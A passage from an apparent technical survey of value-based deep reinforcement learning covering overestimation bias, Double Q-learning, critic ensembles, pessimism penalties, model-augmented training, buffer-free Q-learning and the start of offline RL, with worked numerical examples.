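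### Balancing updates, network width and batch size

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how much data agents need to reach a given return at different replay ratios $\sigma$. The results fitted

$$D(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{c}$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the amount of data that no number of updates can replace, and $b$ and $c$ depend on the task and the target return. Suppose, for illustration, that $D_{\min}$ is 200,000, $b$ is 400,000 and $c$ is 1. Raising the ratio from 1 to 8 then cuts the data from 600,000 transitions to 250,000, but raises the number of updates from 600,000 to 2 million. These savings depend on suitable settings. Rybkin and colleagues found that the batch size and learning rate should fall as the replay ratio rises.

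Network width changes the best batch size too. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained critics with widths from 256 to 4,096 units, replay ratios from 1 to 8 and batches from 4 to 4,096 transitions. Larger batches reduced the TD error on the training data at every width, but in narrow networks they often increased it on held-out transitions, which the researchers call "TD-overfitting". Wide networks could use much larger batches before this happened.

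The wider networks had lower errors on both training and held-out data, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a larger network can usually memorise more of its data. The proposed explanation is that a narrow network cannot keep its estimates for different state-action pairs separate, so fitting one batch closely disturbs other estimates, which are then used to compute later targets. A larger batch makes each update less noisy, so the network fits these poor targets more accurately.

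To test this, the researchers trained a second, passive critic on the main critic's targets, without using it to produce any targets. Held-out error stayed high when the main critic was narrow, even if the passive critic was wide. With a wide main critic, even a narrow passive critic fitted the targets fairly well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network that learned them.

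The fitted rule for the best batch size had a relative error of 49%. This matters little in practice, because agents with batches 1.5 to 8 times the predicted size needed only 16% to 19% more data, though agents with batches less than an eighth of that size needed 52% more. For a larger compute budget, raising only the replay ratio required 26% more data on average than the best combination of network width and replay ratio, and widening only the network required 11% more. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a wider network and a modest increase in the replay ratio.

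Their held-out transitions come from the same distribution as the replay buffer, so the TD errors do not measure how accurate the critic is for the current policy's actions in old states. This problem affects the advice on width and replay ratio less, because that advice is based on the returns that agents achieved. The TD-overfitting explanation is based on held-out error, which shows only that wider networks generalise better to data like their training data. Anyone who raises the replay ratio still needs to measure the loss on the current policy's actions at each new setting.

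## Reducing overestimation in the training targets

The Q-learning target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, so it is too high on average even when each estimate is unbiased. Adjusting the replay ratio or the sampling weights does not change the formula for the target.

### Maximization bias

Suppose all ten actions in a state are worth 0, and the critic's estimates for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates then averages about 1.54. This excess is the maximization bias. If every backup (every use of a next-state estimate in a target) added the same bias at $\gamma = 0.99$, the accumulated bias $b$ would satisfy

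$$b = 0.99\,(b + 1.54)$$

and settle near 152, although every true value is 0.

Real training differs from this calculation in several ways:

- Actions usually differ in value. With two equally good actions the bias is 0.56, but if one is better by 3, the bias is below 0.01, because the errors rarely change which estimate is highest.
- Errors for different actions are correlated, since the network shares weights between them. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias for ten actions, to 0.77.
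- Episodes end. A chain of 20 backups accumulates a bias of about 28.
- The errors are not fresh at every backup. Training averages over many targets, and an agent that tries an overrated action collects data that lower its estimate.

The bias doesn't require the errors to be independent, however. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider $m$ equally good actions whose errors add up to zero and have a mean square of $C$. The highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C = 1$, this minimum is 1/3, and it is reached when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low.

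Overestimation can also occur without noisy data. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a polynomial for each of ten actions to exact true values at sampled states, leaving out two neighbouring states per action. Polynomials flexible enough to match every sample had larger errors at the omitted states than less flexible ones, and their maximum over actions exceeded the true value by more. Exploration does not remove the bias either. For a small bandit-like problem with normally distributed rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on Q-learning's overestimation that holds for every sufficiently exploratory policy.

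If all estimates were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the right actions. But the bias varies between states and actions, and bootstrapping spreads the differences. In two Atari games where DQN's estimates became extremely high, van Hasselt and colleagues found that its scores dropped when the overestimation began.

### Choosing with one critic and valuing with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two critics and updates one of them, at random, after each transition. When it updates $Q_1$, the target is

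$$y_1 = r + \gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

and the roles are reversed for $Q_2$. In the example with ten worthless actions, $Q_1$ still selects an action that it overrates by 1.54 on average. But if the errors of $Q_2$ are independent, its estimate for that action is correct on average.

When actions differ in value, the target can be lower than the best achievable value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, with the same errors as before. $Q_1$ is higher for the worse action 24% of the time, so the target's next-state value averages 0.76, compared with 1.20 for ordinary Q-learning. An average of 0.76 is correct for an agent that follows $Q_1$, but it is below the best achievable value of 1.

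Double DQN avoids training a second critic by using the target network to evaluate the action that the current network selects. But the target network is a delayed copy of the current one, with the same initial weights, the same training data and almost the same history, so it usually also overestimates any action that the current network overestimates for lack of data. In the S1–S2 example, both networks would value R at about 5, and the target for S1 would still be about 4.5.

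The table shows how correlation affects the average next-state value when ten actions are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Next-state value in the target | Critics' errors independent | Critics' errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate of one critic | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Chosen by critic 1, valued by critic 2 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Chosen by critic 1, smaller of the two estimates | −0.05 | 1.28 |
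| Action fixed in advance, smaller of the two estimates | −0.56 | −0.18 |

In the Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues examined, Double DQN's value estimates were much closer to actual returns than DQN's, and its scores were higher in several games. The same idea did little to reduce overestimation in actor-critic methods. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the policy changed so slowly that the current and target networks gave nearly the same estimates, and overestimation remained similar to DDPG's.

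### Deep Double Q-learning

Only in 2025 did Nagarajan and colleagues first post Deep Double Q-learning, which carries the original idea over to deep networks by training two value functions that bootstrap from each other. Each has its own delayed copy, and the target for the first is

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\,Q_{\theta_2'}\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'} Q_{\theta_1'}(s',a')\big)$$

The agent acts on the average of the two. It scored higher than Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less on 42, but its training took about 11% longer.

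Several design choices mattered:

- The value functions share all hidden layers and differ only in their output layers, so both benefit from the same learned features.
- Each draws its own batches from a common buffer, which gave slightly better scores than splitting the buffer in two.
- Both update together every eight steps, where Double DQN updates every four. Doubling the update rate lowered scores on the 11 games tested.
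- Delayed copies both choose and value the action, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes. With fully separate networks, this was clearly more stable than choosing with a live network.
- The two functions start from identical weights. For separate networks with frequent target refreshes, different starting weights hurt performance in some games.

The lower update rate doesn't explain the improvement, because Double DQN did no better when it also updated every eight steps. Deep Double Q-learning generally still overestimated less than Double DQN when both updated every four steps.

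Sharing fewer layers lowers overestimation, but its effect on scores varied widely between games. On *Demon Attack*, the score rose from 10,496 with all hidden layers shared to 91,867 with only the image-processing layers shared and 99,211 with separate networks. On *Venture*, the score fell from 1,160 to 6 and then 0 across the same three setups, although Double DQN scored 629. Separate networks affect feature learning as well as overestimation, so we can't tell from these scores alone which caused the differences.

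### The smaller of two critics, and larger ensembles

Fujimoto and colleagues first tried Double Q-learning with two actors and two critics. It reduced overestimation but didn't eliminate it, because the critics shared a buffer and appeared in each other's targets. In some states, the critic meant to correct the estimate gave an even higher one. TD3 therefore uses the smaller estimate, which can never exceed the first critic's own. SAC does the same, apart from its entropy bonus. The minimum can also be written as

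$$\min(Q_1,Q_2) = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

so it is the average estimate minus a penalty for disagreement. This favours states where the critics' errors vary little, which Fujimoto and colleagues count as an advantage because it leads to safer policy updates.

More critics allow other combinations. *VaDar* (2026) calls an ensemble of critics the standard remedy for overestimation and uses ten by default. The target usually contains either the average or the minimum:

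$$y = r + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{\theta_i'}(s',a') \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = r + \gamma\min_{i\le N} Q_{\theta_i'}(s',a')$$

Averaging ten critics with independent errors reduces the maximization bias in the ten-action example from 1.54 to 0.49. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the bias only to 1.47, because it doesn't remove the error they share.

Taking the minimum lowers the estimates more, and can lower them too much. For an action fixed in advance, the minimum of ten independent estimates is 1.54 too low on average. Randomized ensembled double Q-learning (2021) keeps ten critics but takes the minimum over a random pair, which reduces the average underestimate to 0.56.

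Maxmin Q-learning takes the minimum over critics for each action and then the maximum over actions. In the ten-action example with independent errors, its estimate is 0.67 too high with two critics and almost exactly right with four. The best number of critics therefore depends on how many actions have similar values and how correlated the errors are, which are not known in advance and can differ between states.

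### The price of pessimism

If every backup used the minimum of two unbiased, independent estimates for a fixed action, the bias of −0.56 would accumulate to about −56 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their values through the targets. But avoiding these actions also prevents their estimates from being corrected, as with R when it was rated at −1 and its actual reward was 3.

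A large enough penalty for uncertainty can make an agent rank a familiar action above a better one it has rarely tried, because critics tend to disagree most about rarely tried actions. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a familiar action worth 1, estimated at 1.01, and an unvisited one worth 2, estimated at 2.1. They subtract penalties of 0.01 and 0.5 and conclude that pessimism reverses the ranking. But the penalised estimates are 1.0 and 1.6, so the unvisited action still ranks higher. Its penalty would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the ranking.

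The opposite approach, optimism in the face of uncertainty, is a long-standing exploration principle that gives uncertain actions a bonus so that the agent tries them. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, argues on these grounds that the agent should seek out actions that are uncertain for lack of data rather than penalize them.

Maximization bias is a poor substitute for such a bonus. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that it appears only after an update, when the estimate seems certain, so it doesn't reliably direct the agent to actions it knows little about. It can also damage the network. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes overestimated extrapolation as benign for exploration, but says it makes the value network's weights explode and reduces the network's ability to keep learning.

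Some evidence suggests that overestimation can help. Gao and colleagues added a random reward, averaging 1, to one step in every 50 during training. SAC then did worse on two simulated robots but better on Hopper. Gao and colleagues suggest that overestimation encouraged exploration, but the added rewards also made longer episodes more valuable, which could help on a task that ends when the robot falls.

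An agent can use pessimism and optimism for different purposes, with a low estimate in the targets and a high one for choosing which actions to try:

$$Q_{\text{target}} = \bar Q - \beta_1\,\sigma, \qquad Q_{\text{explore}} = \bar Q + \beta_2\,\sigma$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the critics' average and $\sigma$ measures their disagreement. Optimistic actor-critic, from the 2019 paper that described pessimistic underexploration, explores this way. Suppose two critics give the underrated R values of −3 and 1, so $\bar Q$ is −1 and $\sigma$, half the difference, is 2. With $\beta_2 = 1.5$, the exploratory estimate is 2, above L's value of 1, so the agent tries R. If both critics gave R a value of −1, there would be no bonus and the agent would keep choosing L.

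Other methods adjust the degree of pessimism during training. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) cites a 2021 method that does this to correct TD3's underestimation. Özalp describes a later one that adjusts the penalty until the average bias on stored actions is zero. That average can be zero even when the critic overestimates the value of an action in one state and underestimates that of an action in another.

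### Setting pessimism by estimated uncertainty

Özalp's stochastic actor-critic, STAC, needs only one critic. For each state-action pair, this critic outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describes how much the pair's one-step targets vary. The target is

$$y = r + \gamma\big[\mu(s',a') - \beta\,\sigma(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big]$$

and the actor also maximises $\mu - \beta\sigma$ plus the entropy bonus. The spread comes from random rewards and transitions and from changes in the policy. It is not meant to measure missing data.

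No single value of $\beta$ worked on every task. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the return on Hopper from 1,132 to 3,364, but reduced it from 14,490 to 7,603 on HalfCheetah and from 266 to −78 on a lunar landing task. Özalp used STAC's best setting for each task when comparing it with other algorithms, which favours STAC. STAC learned Hopper only with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

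Gao and colleagues' method, CWAC, makes the pessimism random. It replaces each estimate by

$$Z(s,a) = Q(s,a) - |\epsilon|\,\sigma(s,a), \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.8)$$

and then takes the smaller of two such values in the target. With a variance of 0.8, the penalty averages 0.71 $\sigma$. Because it varies, an uncertain action sometimes escapes most of the penalty, which leaves room for exploration. The method also gives less weight to updates at uncertain pairs, so a transition with twice the average $\sigma$ gets about a quarter of the usual weight. This limits damage from unreliable targets, but could also slow learning from the first try of a new action, when the estimated uncertainty may be high and the evidence is most valuable. CWAC used the same settings for its main comparisons, so its results involve less tuning than STAC's.

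*CARE-VI*, the method of Zou and colleagues, returns to the separation of choosing and valuing. Two critics rank several candidate actions, and a third contributes to the choice and checks the chosen action $a^*$. The checked value is

$$V = \min\Big\{Q_{\text{eval}}(s',a^*),\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_1(s',a^*) + Q_2(s',a^*)\big)\Big\}$$

which the method blends into the usual target, with less weight when the critics disagree. In a test with artificial critic errors, reusing the score that had selected an action produced a persistent upward bias, while a separate evaluator kept the bias near zero. But the researchers gave that evaluator different errors by construction. In the full algorithm, all three critics train on the same targets, so their errors are probably more alike. Removing any one of the method's three main components reduced returns by 4% to 5% on average.

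### Filtering the critic's gradient

A better training target does not guarantee a better update direction for the actor. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) notes that TD training fits the critic's values without directly constraining its slope with respect to the action. *FLAG* (2026) avoids using this slope by training the actor on a weighted average over sampled actions, with weights based on the critic's estimates. It performed more steadily than gradient-based methods when the critic was poorly trained.

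Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *QF3*, keep the slope but use it only near stored actions. Their actor is a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into an action by following a learned velocity. For a stored action $a_{\text{buf}}$, noise $\epsilon$ and a random time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the method forms the mixture $x_\tau = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau a_{\text{buf}}$. The velocity that leads to the stored action is $a_{\text{buf}} - \epsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the network's velocity minus this one. The critic then evaluates the action

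$$\hat a = a_{\text{buf}} + (1-\tau)\,\text{clip}(\delta,\,-c,\,c)$$

where $c$ is a fixed limit, and the gradient that reaches dimension $i$ of the velocity is

$$(1-\tau)\,m_i\,\frac{\partial Q(s,\hat a)}{\partial a_i}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\delta_i| < c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the stored action is 0.2, $\tau = 0.6$ and $c = 0.5$. If $\delta = 0.3$, the critic evaluates the action 0.32 and its gradient reaches the actor. If $\delta = 0.9$, the critic evaluates the action 0.4, but the gradient reaching the actor is zero. A separate imitation term is always active, so it still pulls the actor back towards the stored action.

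Without the clip, learning collapsed on a simulated humanoid even when the actor's learning rate was ten times lower. Late in training, after 500,000 steps, the filter still blocked the critic's gradient for 15% of action dimensions on Ant and 18% on Humanoid. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained policy that puts bottles in a bin, its success rate rose from 91% to 95% and successful episodes became 22% shorter.

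The table compares the four methods that adjust pessimism or filter gradients.

| Method | Main change | Results | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | One critic, with a penalty for variable targets | Best of four algorithms on 4 of 9 tasks; beat a version using the smaller of two critics on 8 | 5 |
| CWAC | Random penalty and less weight on uncertain pairs | Best of six algorithms on 18 of 22 tasks | 10 |
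| *CARE-VI* | Separate critic to check the chosen action | Highest mean return in all 12 combinations of algorithm and task | 3 |
| *QF3* | Critic's gradient only near stored actions | Competitive with other flow methods on 4 tasks; within about 4% of a fast version of TD3 at humanoid walking | 3 |

The baselines and tasks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Most of the results are returns, which could improve for reasons other than lower value error.

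### Two environments with the same log

These methods reduce different errors. A second critic reduces the part of the maximization bias that the two critics don't share, and an ensemble average reduces random variation. Penalties help when the estimated uncertainty reflects the actual error. *QF3* limits how far errors in the critic's gradient can move the actor away from the data.

None of these algorithms can determine the value of R in the S1–S2 example. The log contains $a$ and L but not R, so it would be identical whether R gives a reward of 0 or 3. Given that log and the same initial weights, each algorithm would produce the same estimate for R in both cases. An estimate below 1 leads to the right choice if the reward is 0 and the wrong choice if it is 3. When the agent has only a fixed dataset and cannot try R, underestimating is often the safer mistake, and conservative methods are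 designed to make it. An agent that can still act needs to try R once to learn its reward.

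## Supplying the actions the data lack

When the data lack an action that the current policy takes, the critic can learn about it from new experience or from outcomes simulated by a learned model. Alternatively, training can drop the old experience whose targets depend on that action.

When an agent stops taking an action, it no longer tests the critic's estimate of that action's value. A learned model of the environment could supply an estimate of the action's outcome. Alternatively, the agent could discard the old transitions in its replay buffer, so that no update would use the critic's untested estimate.

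Fresh experience is the most reliable evidence and helped greatly in the tandem experiments, but it covers only states the current policy visits.

### Simulating one step

Voelcker and colleagues designed MAD-TD (model-augmented data for temporal difference learning) to supply the current policy's actions in old states. It adds to TD3 a world model that works with a compressed form of each state, which a learned encoder produces. Training repeats these steps:

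1. Act in the environment and store the transition.
2. Update the encoder and the model once on stored transitions.
3. Draw 512 transitions from the buffer. In 5% of them, about 26, keep the state $s$ but replace the recorded action with the current policy's action $\pi(s)$, and the recorded outcome with the model's predictions $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$.
4. Update the critic on the whole batch as usual. For a simulated transition, the target is $\hat r + \gamma \min_i Q_{\theta_i'}(\hat s', \pi(\hat s'))$.
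5. Update the actor, then repeat from step 3 until the agent has made the chosen number of updates, eight by default.

The next state stored in one transition is usually the starting state of another. Step 3 therefore trains the critic on pairs of an old state and a new action, the same kind of pair that the targets for real transitions use.

In the S1–S2 example with R overrated at 5, the policy takes R, so the method simulates R from the stored state S2. If the model predicts a reward of 0.2, the estimate for R falls towards 0.2. L then becomes the better choice, and the estimate for S1 settles at 0.9. If R is underrated, the policy takes L and the method never simulates R.

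A share of 5% is not always enough. In the earlier version where S1 and R share a weight, each refresh of the targets multiplied the weight by 1.8. Suppose the buffer holds equal numbers of S1 and S2 transitions and the model correctly predicts a reward of 0 for R. Replacing 5% of the batch lowers the factor to 1.5, but the estimates stop growing only if the share exceeds 20%. A 5% share was enough in the experiments, which suggests that the networks there could distinguish old actions from new ones much better than this one-weight critic.

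### Results on the dog and humanoid tasks

Voelcker and colleagues tested MAD-TD mainly on simulated dogs and humanoids, with ten seeds per task. Without simulated transitions, returns on the dog tasks stagnated or fell as the replay ratio rose from 1 to 8 and 16. With them, returns rose or held steady, and the early overestimation disappeared. The version without simulated transitions still trained the encoder and the model, so better features do not explain the difference. Once learning was stable, extra updates brought little benefit except on the hardest dog task, running.

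The main comparison was with BRO, a 2024 algorithm for high replay ratios that combines a large regularised network, optimistic exploration and periodic resets. MAD-TD matched or exceeded BRO's overall returns, and was well ahead after a million steps when each action lasted two simulator steps. BRO did not learn reliably without resets, while adding resets to MAD-TD barely changed its results. Even when their final returns were similar, MAD-TD lost less reward during training, which matters if the agent has to perform its task while it learns.

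Voelcker and colleagues conclude that wrong values for the current policy's actions are probably a major cause of failure at high replay ratios, and they find no sign of the primacy bias in these tasks. However, on a wider set of control tasks, resets still helped in some cases when MAD-TD did not use its model to plan one step ahead, as it normally does when acting. This weakens their conclusion, because simulated training data alone had not removed every problem that resets address.

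Three further experiments varied the simulated data:

- **Random actions.** When the model simulated uniformly random actions instead of the policy's, returns fell almost to the level without simulated data. Extra data as such was therefore not what helped.
- **Smaller models.** Returns fell steadily as the model's layers shrank from 512 units. A model with 64 units still helped somewhat, but smaller ones made the agent worse than having no simulated data.
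- **More simulated data.** Shares above 5% brought small gains on some humanoid tasks, but very large shares lowered returns, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the model's errors.

MAD-TD also did worse than BRO on some simple tasks. It learned slowly on robotic manipulation tasks where the agent rarely saw a reward early on, and a more accurate critic does not help the agent find its first reward.

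### Why trust the model more than the critic?

The model has no data on the missing actions either, so its predictions for them are also extrapolations. Voelcker and colleagues give two reasons to expect smaller errors with the model. First, the actor's search favors actions that the critic overrates, but the model's errors do not depend on that search. Second, early in training, when coverage is poor and critics tend to diverge, a slightly wrong estimate that converges is better than one that does not.

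The second reason is stronger. The model learns mostly from recorded rewards and next states, so its errors do not feed back into its own targets as a critic's do. A small bias in the model can still accumulate in the critic's values. If the model overpredicts the reward by 0.1 at every step, a critic that fits its predictions ends up 10 too high at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The first reason holds only while the model has little influence. Once the critic trains on the model's predictions, it gives high estimates to actions whose outcomes the model overrates, and the actor moves towards those actions. Maximizing the critic's estimates then exploits the model's errors, which is consistent with the harm from very large shares of model-generated data. The model and the critic are also not fully independent, because they share an encoder and part of the model's loss compares the critic's estimates at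 the predicted and observed next states.

The model is likely to fail where a small change in the action has an abrupt effect, such as a foot slipping, and the buffer contains no example of that effect. It also starts only from stored states, so it adds nothing about places the agent has never been.

Recording the model's prediction error on each new transition before training on it is a check that takes little extra computation. These transitions contain the current policy's actions, but only in the states it now visits. Checking the model in old states still requires the simulator test described earlier.

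### Q-learning without a replay buffer

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced the parallelised Q-network (PQN), which has no target network. PQN runs many copies of the environment at once on a graphics processor and follows the current epsilon-greedy policy in each for a few steps. It trains the network on this small batch a few times, then discards the batch.

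The targets combine recorded rewards with estimates, working backwards from the end of each short stretch:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\big]$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary Q-learning target, and with $\lambda = 1$ it uses only recorded rewards until the stretch ends. A value of 0.65 worked best on a set of ten Atari games. In the S1–S2 example, suppose R's value is overestimated at 5 and the agent takes R and receives 0. The target for S1 is then $0.9 \times (0.65 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 5) = 1.575$ instead of 4.5, and the same batch trains the estimate for R towards 0.

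PQN relies on layer normalisation for stability. Consider a small change to the weights that shifts the estimate at a recorded pair by $x$ and the estimate at the next pair by $x'$. Ignoring the network's curvature, the update amplifies this change if $\gamma x'x - x^2$ is positive on average. In the earlier two-state example, $x = 1$ and $x' = 2$ give 0.98 for an update at state 1, hence the divergence. For any $x$,

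$$\gamma x' x - x^2 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2 x'^2}{4}$$

so a limit on $x'$ also limits the amplification. Layer normalisation provides one by fixing the scale of the features, whatever data the network trains on. A small penalty on the size of the weights can cancel what remains. Gallici and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network of this kind converges, even with off-policy data, and the combination stabilised Baird's counterexample.

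Convergence does not make the values correct, as the S1–S2 critic showed.

In the Atari experiments, PQN beat PPO on the ten games and trained in one hour instead of two and a half. After another 100 million frames, which take half an hour, it matched the median score of Rainbow, which needs about three days per game. PQN reached human level on 40 of 57 games and fell short mainly on those that are hard to explore.

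A version with a replay buffer of a million transitions reached the same final performance but took about six times as long. This result supports dropping the buffer to save time and memory, but it provides no evidence that old data had been making the critic worse.

PQN has since become a common starting point for value-based methods with discrete actions. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) built a new image-processing network on it, and *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) used PQN as its value-based method. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied why batch normalisation had harmed PQN, in experiments that included 26 Atari games. In November 2026, *φTD* (2026) still used PQN as a strong baseline, and several φTD variants performed about equally well.

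### What discarding old data loses

PQN's data are nearly on-policy, as *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) describes them. Gallici and colleagues still call the method off-policy because the agent explores with random actions, while the target assumes the best-rated action. This mismatch is largest at the start of training, when every action is random.

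Like an on-policy critic, PQN's critic stops learning about states the policy has left, though its value estimates for those states can still drift. Data from a rare success is used for a few updates and then discarded, although Rainbow's results on *Montezuma's Revenge* suggest that such data can be worth keeping. Running more copies of the policy helps only partly. According to *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many copies of one policy produce similar trajectories, and for methods such as PPO each added copy helps less.

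Nor does fresh data cover the policy's next change. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, address this for continuous actions. Their method, REPPO, trains a critic only on the latest policy's data and lets the actor follow the critic's slope. Since the critic is accurate only where the previous policy gathered data, REPPO limits how far each update can move the policy:

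$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two action distributions, and a second constraint keeps the policy random enough to explore. REPPO uses neither a target network nor the smaller of two critics' estimates. It clearly outperformed PPO on simulated control tasks and performed about as well as FastTD3, a parallel version of TD3 whose buffer held 10 million transitions.

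FastTD3 takes a middle course, combining thousands of parallel environments with a replay buffer. *FastTD3* (2025) uses batches of 32,768 transitions and suggests that their diversity makes updates less off-policy in effect. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that favouring recent transitions improves this kind of training when there are few updates relative to the amount of data collected.

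Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also favour recent data in *WarpSAC*, and they adjust the safeguards to the amount of data. They keep two critics and a limit on the size of the weights when there are few environments, but drop both in massively parallel simulation. A measure of learning speed and performance rose by an average of 4.5% over the algorithm they started from in the first setting and 23.1% in the second. They attribute the difference to broader coverage, though the two settings also use different tasks.

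PQN and these parallel methods depend on a fast simulator. A single real robot cannot replace its old data so quickly, so MAD-TD suits it better if the model is good enough.

### Critics that take the policy as input

An ordinary critic has to relearn its values whenever the actor changes. A functional critic takes a description of the policy as an extra input and estimates $Q(s,a,\pi)$, so it can keep separate values for different policies and generalise between them.

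The idea is several years old, but a 2023 benchmark found the earlier versions uncompetitive with TD3. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, combine it with current training methods. Their critic describes a policy by running its actor on 512 learned test states and summarising the resulting actions and internal signals. They train ten actors and ten critics, and each critic learns from every stored transition once for each actor $\pi_j$:

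$$y_j = r + \gamma\,Q_{\theta'}\big(s',\,\pi_j(s'),\,\pi_j\big)$$

In the S1–S2 example, the stored transition from S1 gives a target of 0.9 for an actor that takes L and 4.5 for one that takes R, so the error at R no longer has to distort the value of the policy that takes L. But the data still contain no evidence about R's reward. They will include it only if an actor that prefers R acts, which can happen because the method picks one of the ten actors at random for each episode.

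Bai and colleagues prove a convergence result for a simplified version. It assumes that the values of all policies are linear in known features $\phi^\pi(s,a)$, and that Bellman completeness holds at least approximately. It also needs the following coverage measure to be finite for the target policy $\pi$ and the data's distribution $\mu$:

$$C(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[\phi^{\pi\top}A^{-1}\phi^\pi\big],\qquad A = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\phi^\pi\phi^{\pi\top}\big]$$

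With a separate feature for each pair, $C$ is the sum of the density ratios $d^\pi/\mu$ and is infinite for a policy that takes the unlogged R. With shared features, $C$ can be finite even if some pairs are missing from the data, because the assumptions then determine the missing pairs' values from those of the logged pairs. The algorithm collects new data when $C$ grows too large, and re-evaluates the policy when the actor has moved too far for the critic's slope to be reliable. Under further smoothness conditions, the policy gradient then becomes small on average, down to a limit set by the critic's error, but the policy can still be poor, as the stuck DDPG actors showed.

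The neural version in the main experiments uses neither of these checks, so the theorem does not cover it. On eight dog and humanoid tasks, with four seeds each, it matched or exceeded the mean return of the best baseline. The baselines included strengthened versions of SAC and TD3 with ten critics and ten critic updates per actor update. However, the functional critics trained on every transition for ten actors, which takes more computation, and the group of actors may have improved exploration. Bai and colleagues say they cannot attribute the gains to the policy input alone.

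A smaller experiment tested the coverage check itself on *dog walk*. The agent estimated $C$ from the critics' learned features and skipped data collection when the estimate was low. It skipped a substantial share of the collection rounds and learned from fewer environment steps. The experiment had only four runs. Because features from early training can make the estimate misleading, the check was switched on at two different times across these runs.

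## Training on a fixed dataset and then continuing online

In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, an agent learns entirely from a fixed dataset, without acting in its environment. Researchers use it where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. Critic errors do the most damage in this setting because the actor still moves towards actions the critic overrates, but the agent never tries them, so no new data corrects the estimates.

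### Three batches of data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem with DDPG agents on simulated robots, mainly the one-legged Hopper. In each of three experiments, a second agent trained on a million transitions that it had not gathered:

- **Final buffer.** One agent trained for a million steps with large exploration noise, $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.5)$, on its actions. A new agent then trained on everything the first had stored.
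- **Concurrent.** Two agents trained side by side on the same growing buffer, which only the first one filled, with the usual noise of $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent acted as an expert and gathered the data. The researchers trained 15 such agents and used the best five.

They ran five random seeds and scored each agent every 5,000 steps over ten episodes without noise. To check the critic, they took 100 stored state-action pairs and ran the current policy from each to the end of the episode.

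In all three experiments, the second agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When the two agents trained concurrently, in a forerunner of the tandem experiments, the performance gap was large in every trial. The second agent also failed when it trained on the final buffer, even though that data was highly varied. With expert data, the second agent soon chose actions the expert never took, and its estimates diverged rapidly. Expert data contains few bad actions, so training on it does little to lower the critic's estimates for those actions.

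Poor data can be enough to learn from if they cover the problem. On two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, DDPG learned from 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour. On Atari, where coverage is harder, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained existing methods on data from a single policy. These methods did worse than both that policy and an online DQN.

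### Four ways to stay close to the data

**Restricting the actions.** Fujimoto and colleagues proposed that the maximum in the Q-learning target should range only over actions in the batch $\mathcal{B}$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

In the S1–S2 example, this leaves only L at S2, so the estimate at S1 settles at 0.9 regardless of the critic's estimate for R. If the environment is deterministic and the batch contains whole episodes, this rule finds the best policy that uses only logged actions. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any logged state. In a random environment, the batch must also contain enough samples to estimate how often each outcome occurs, because a single lucky try can make a bad action look good.

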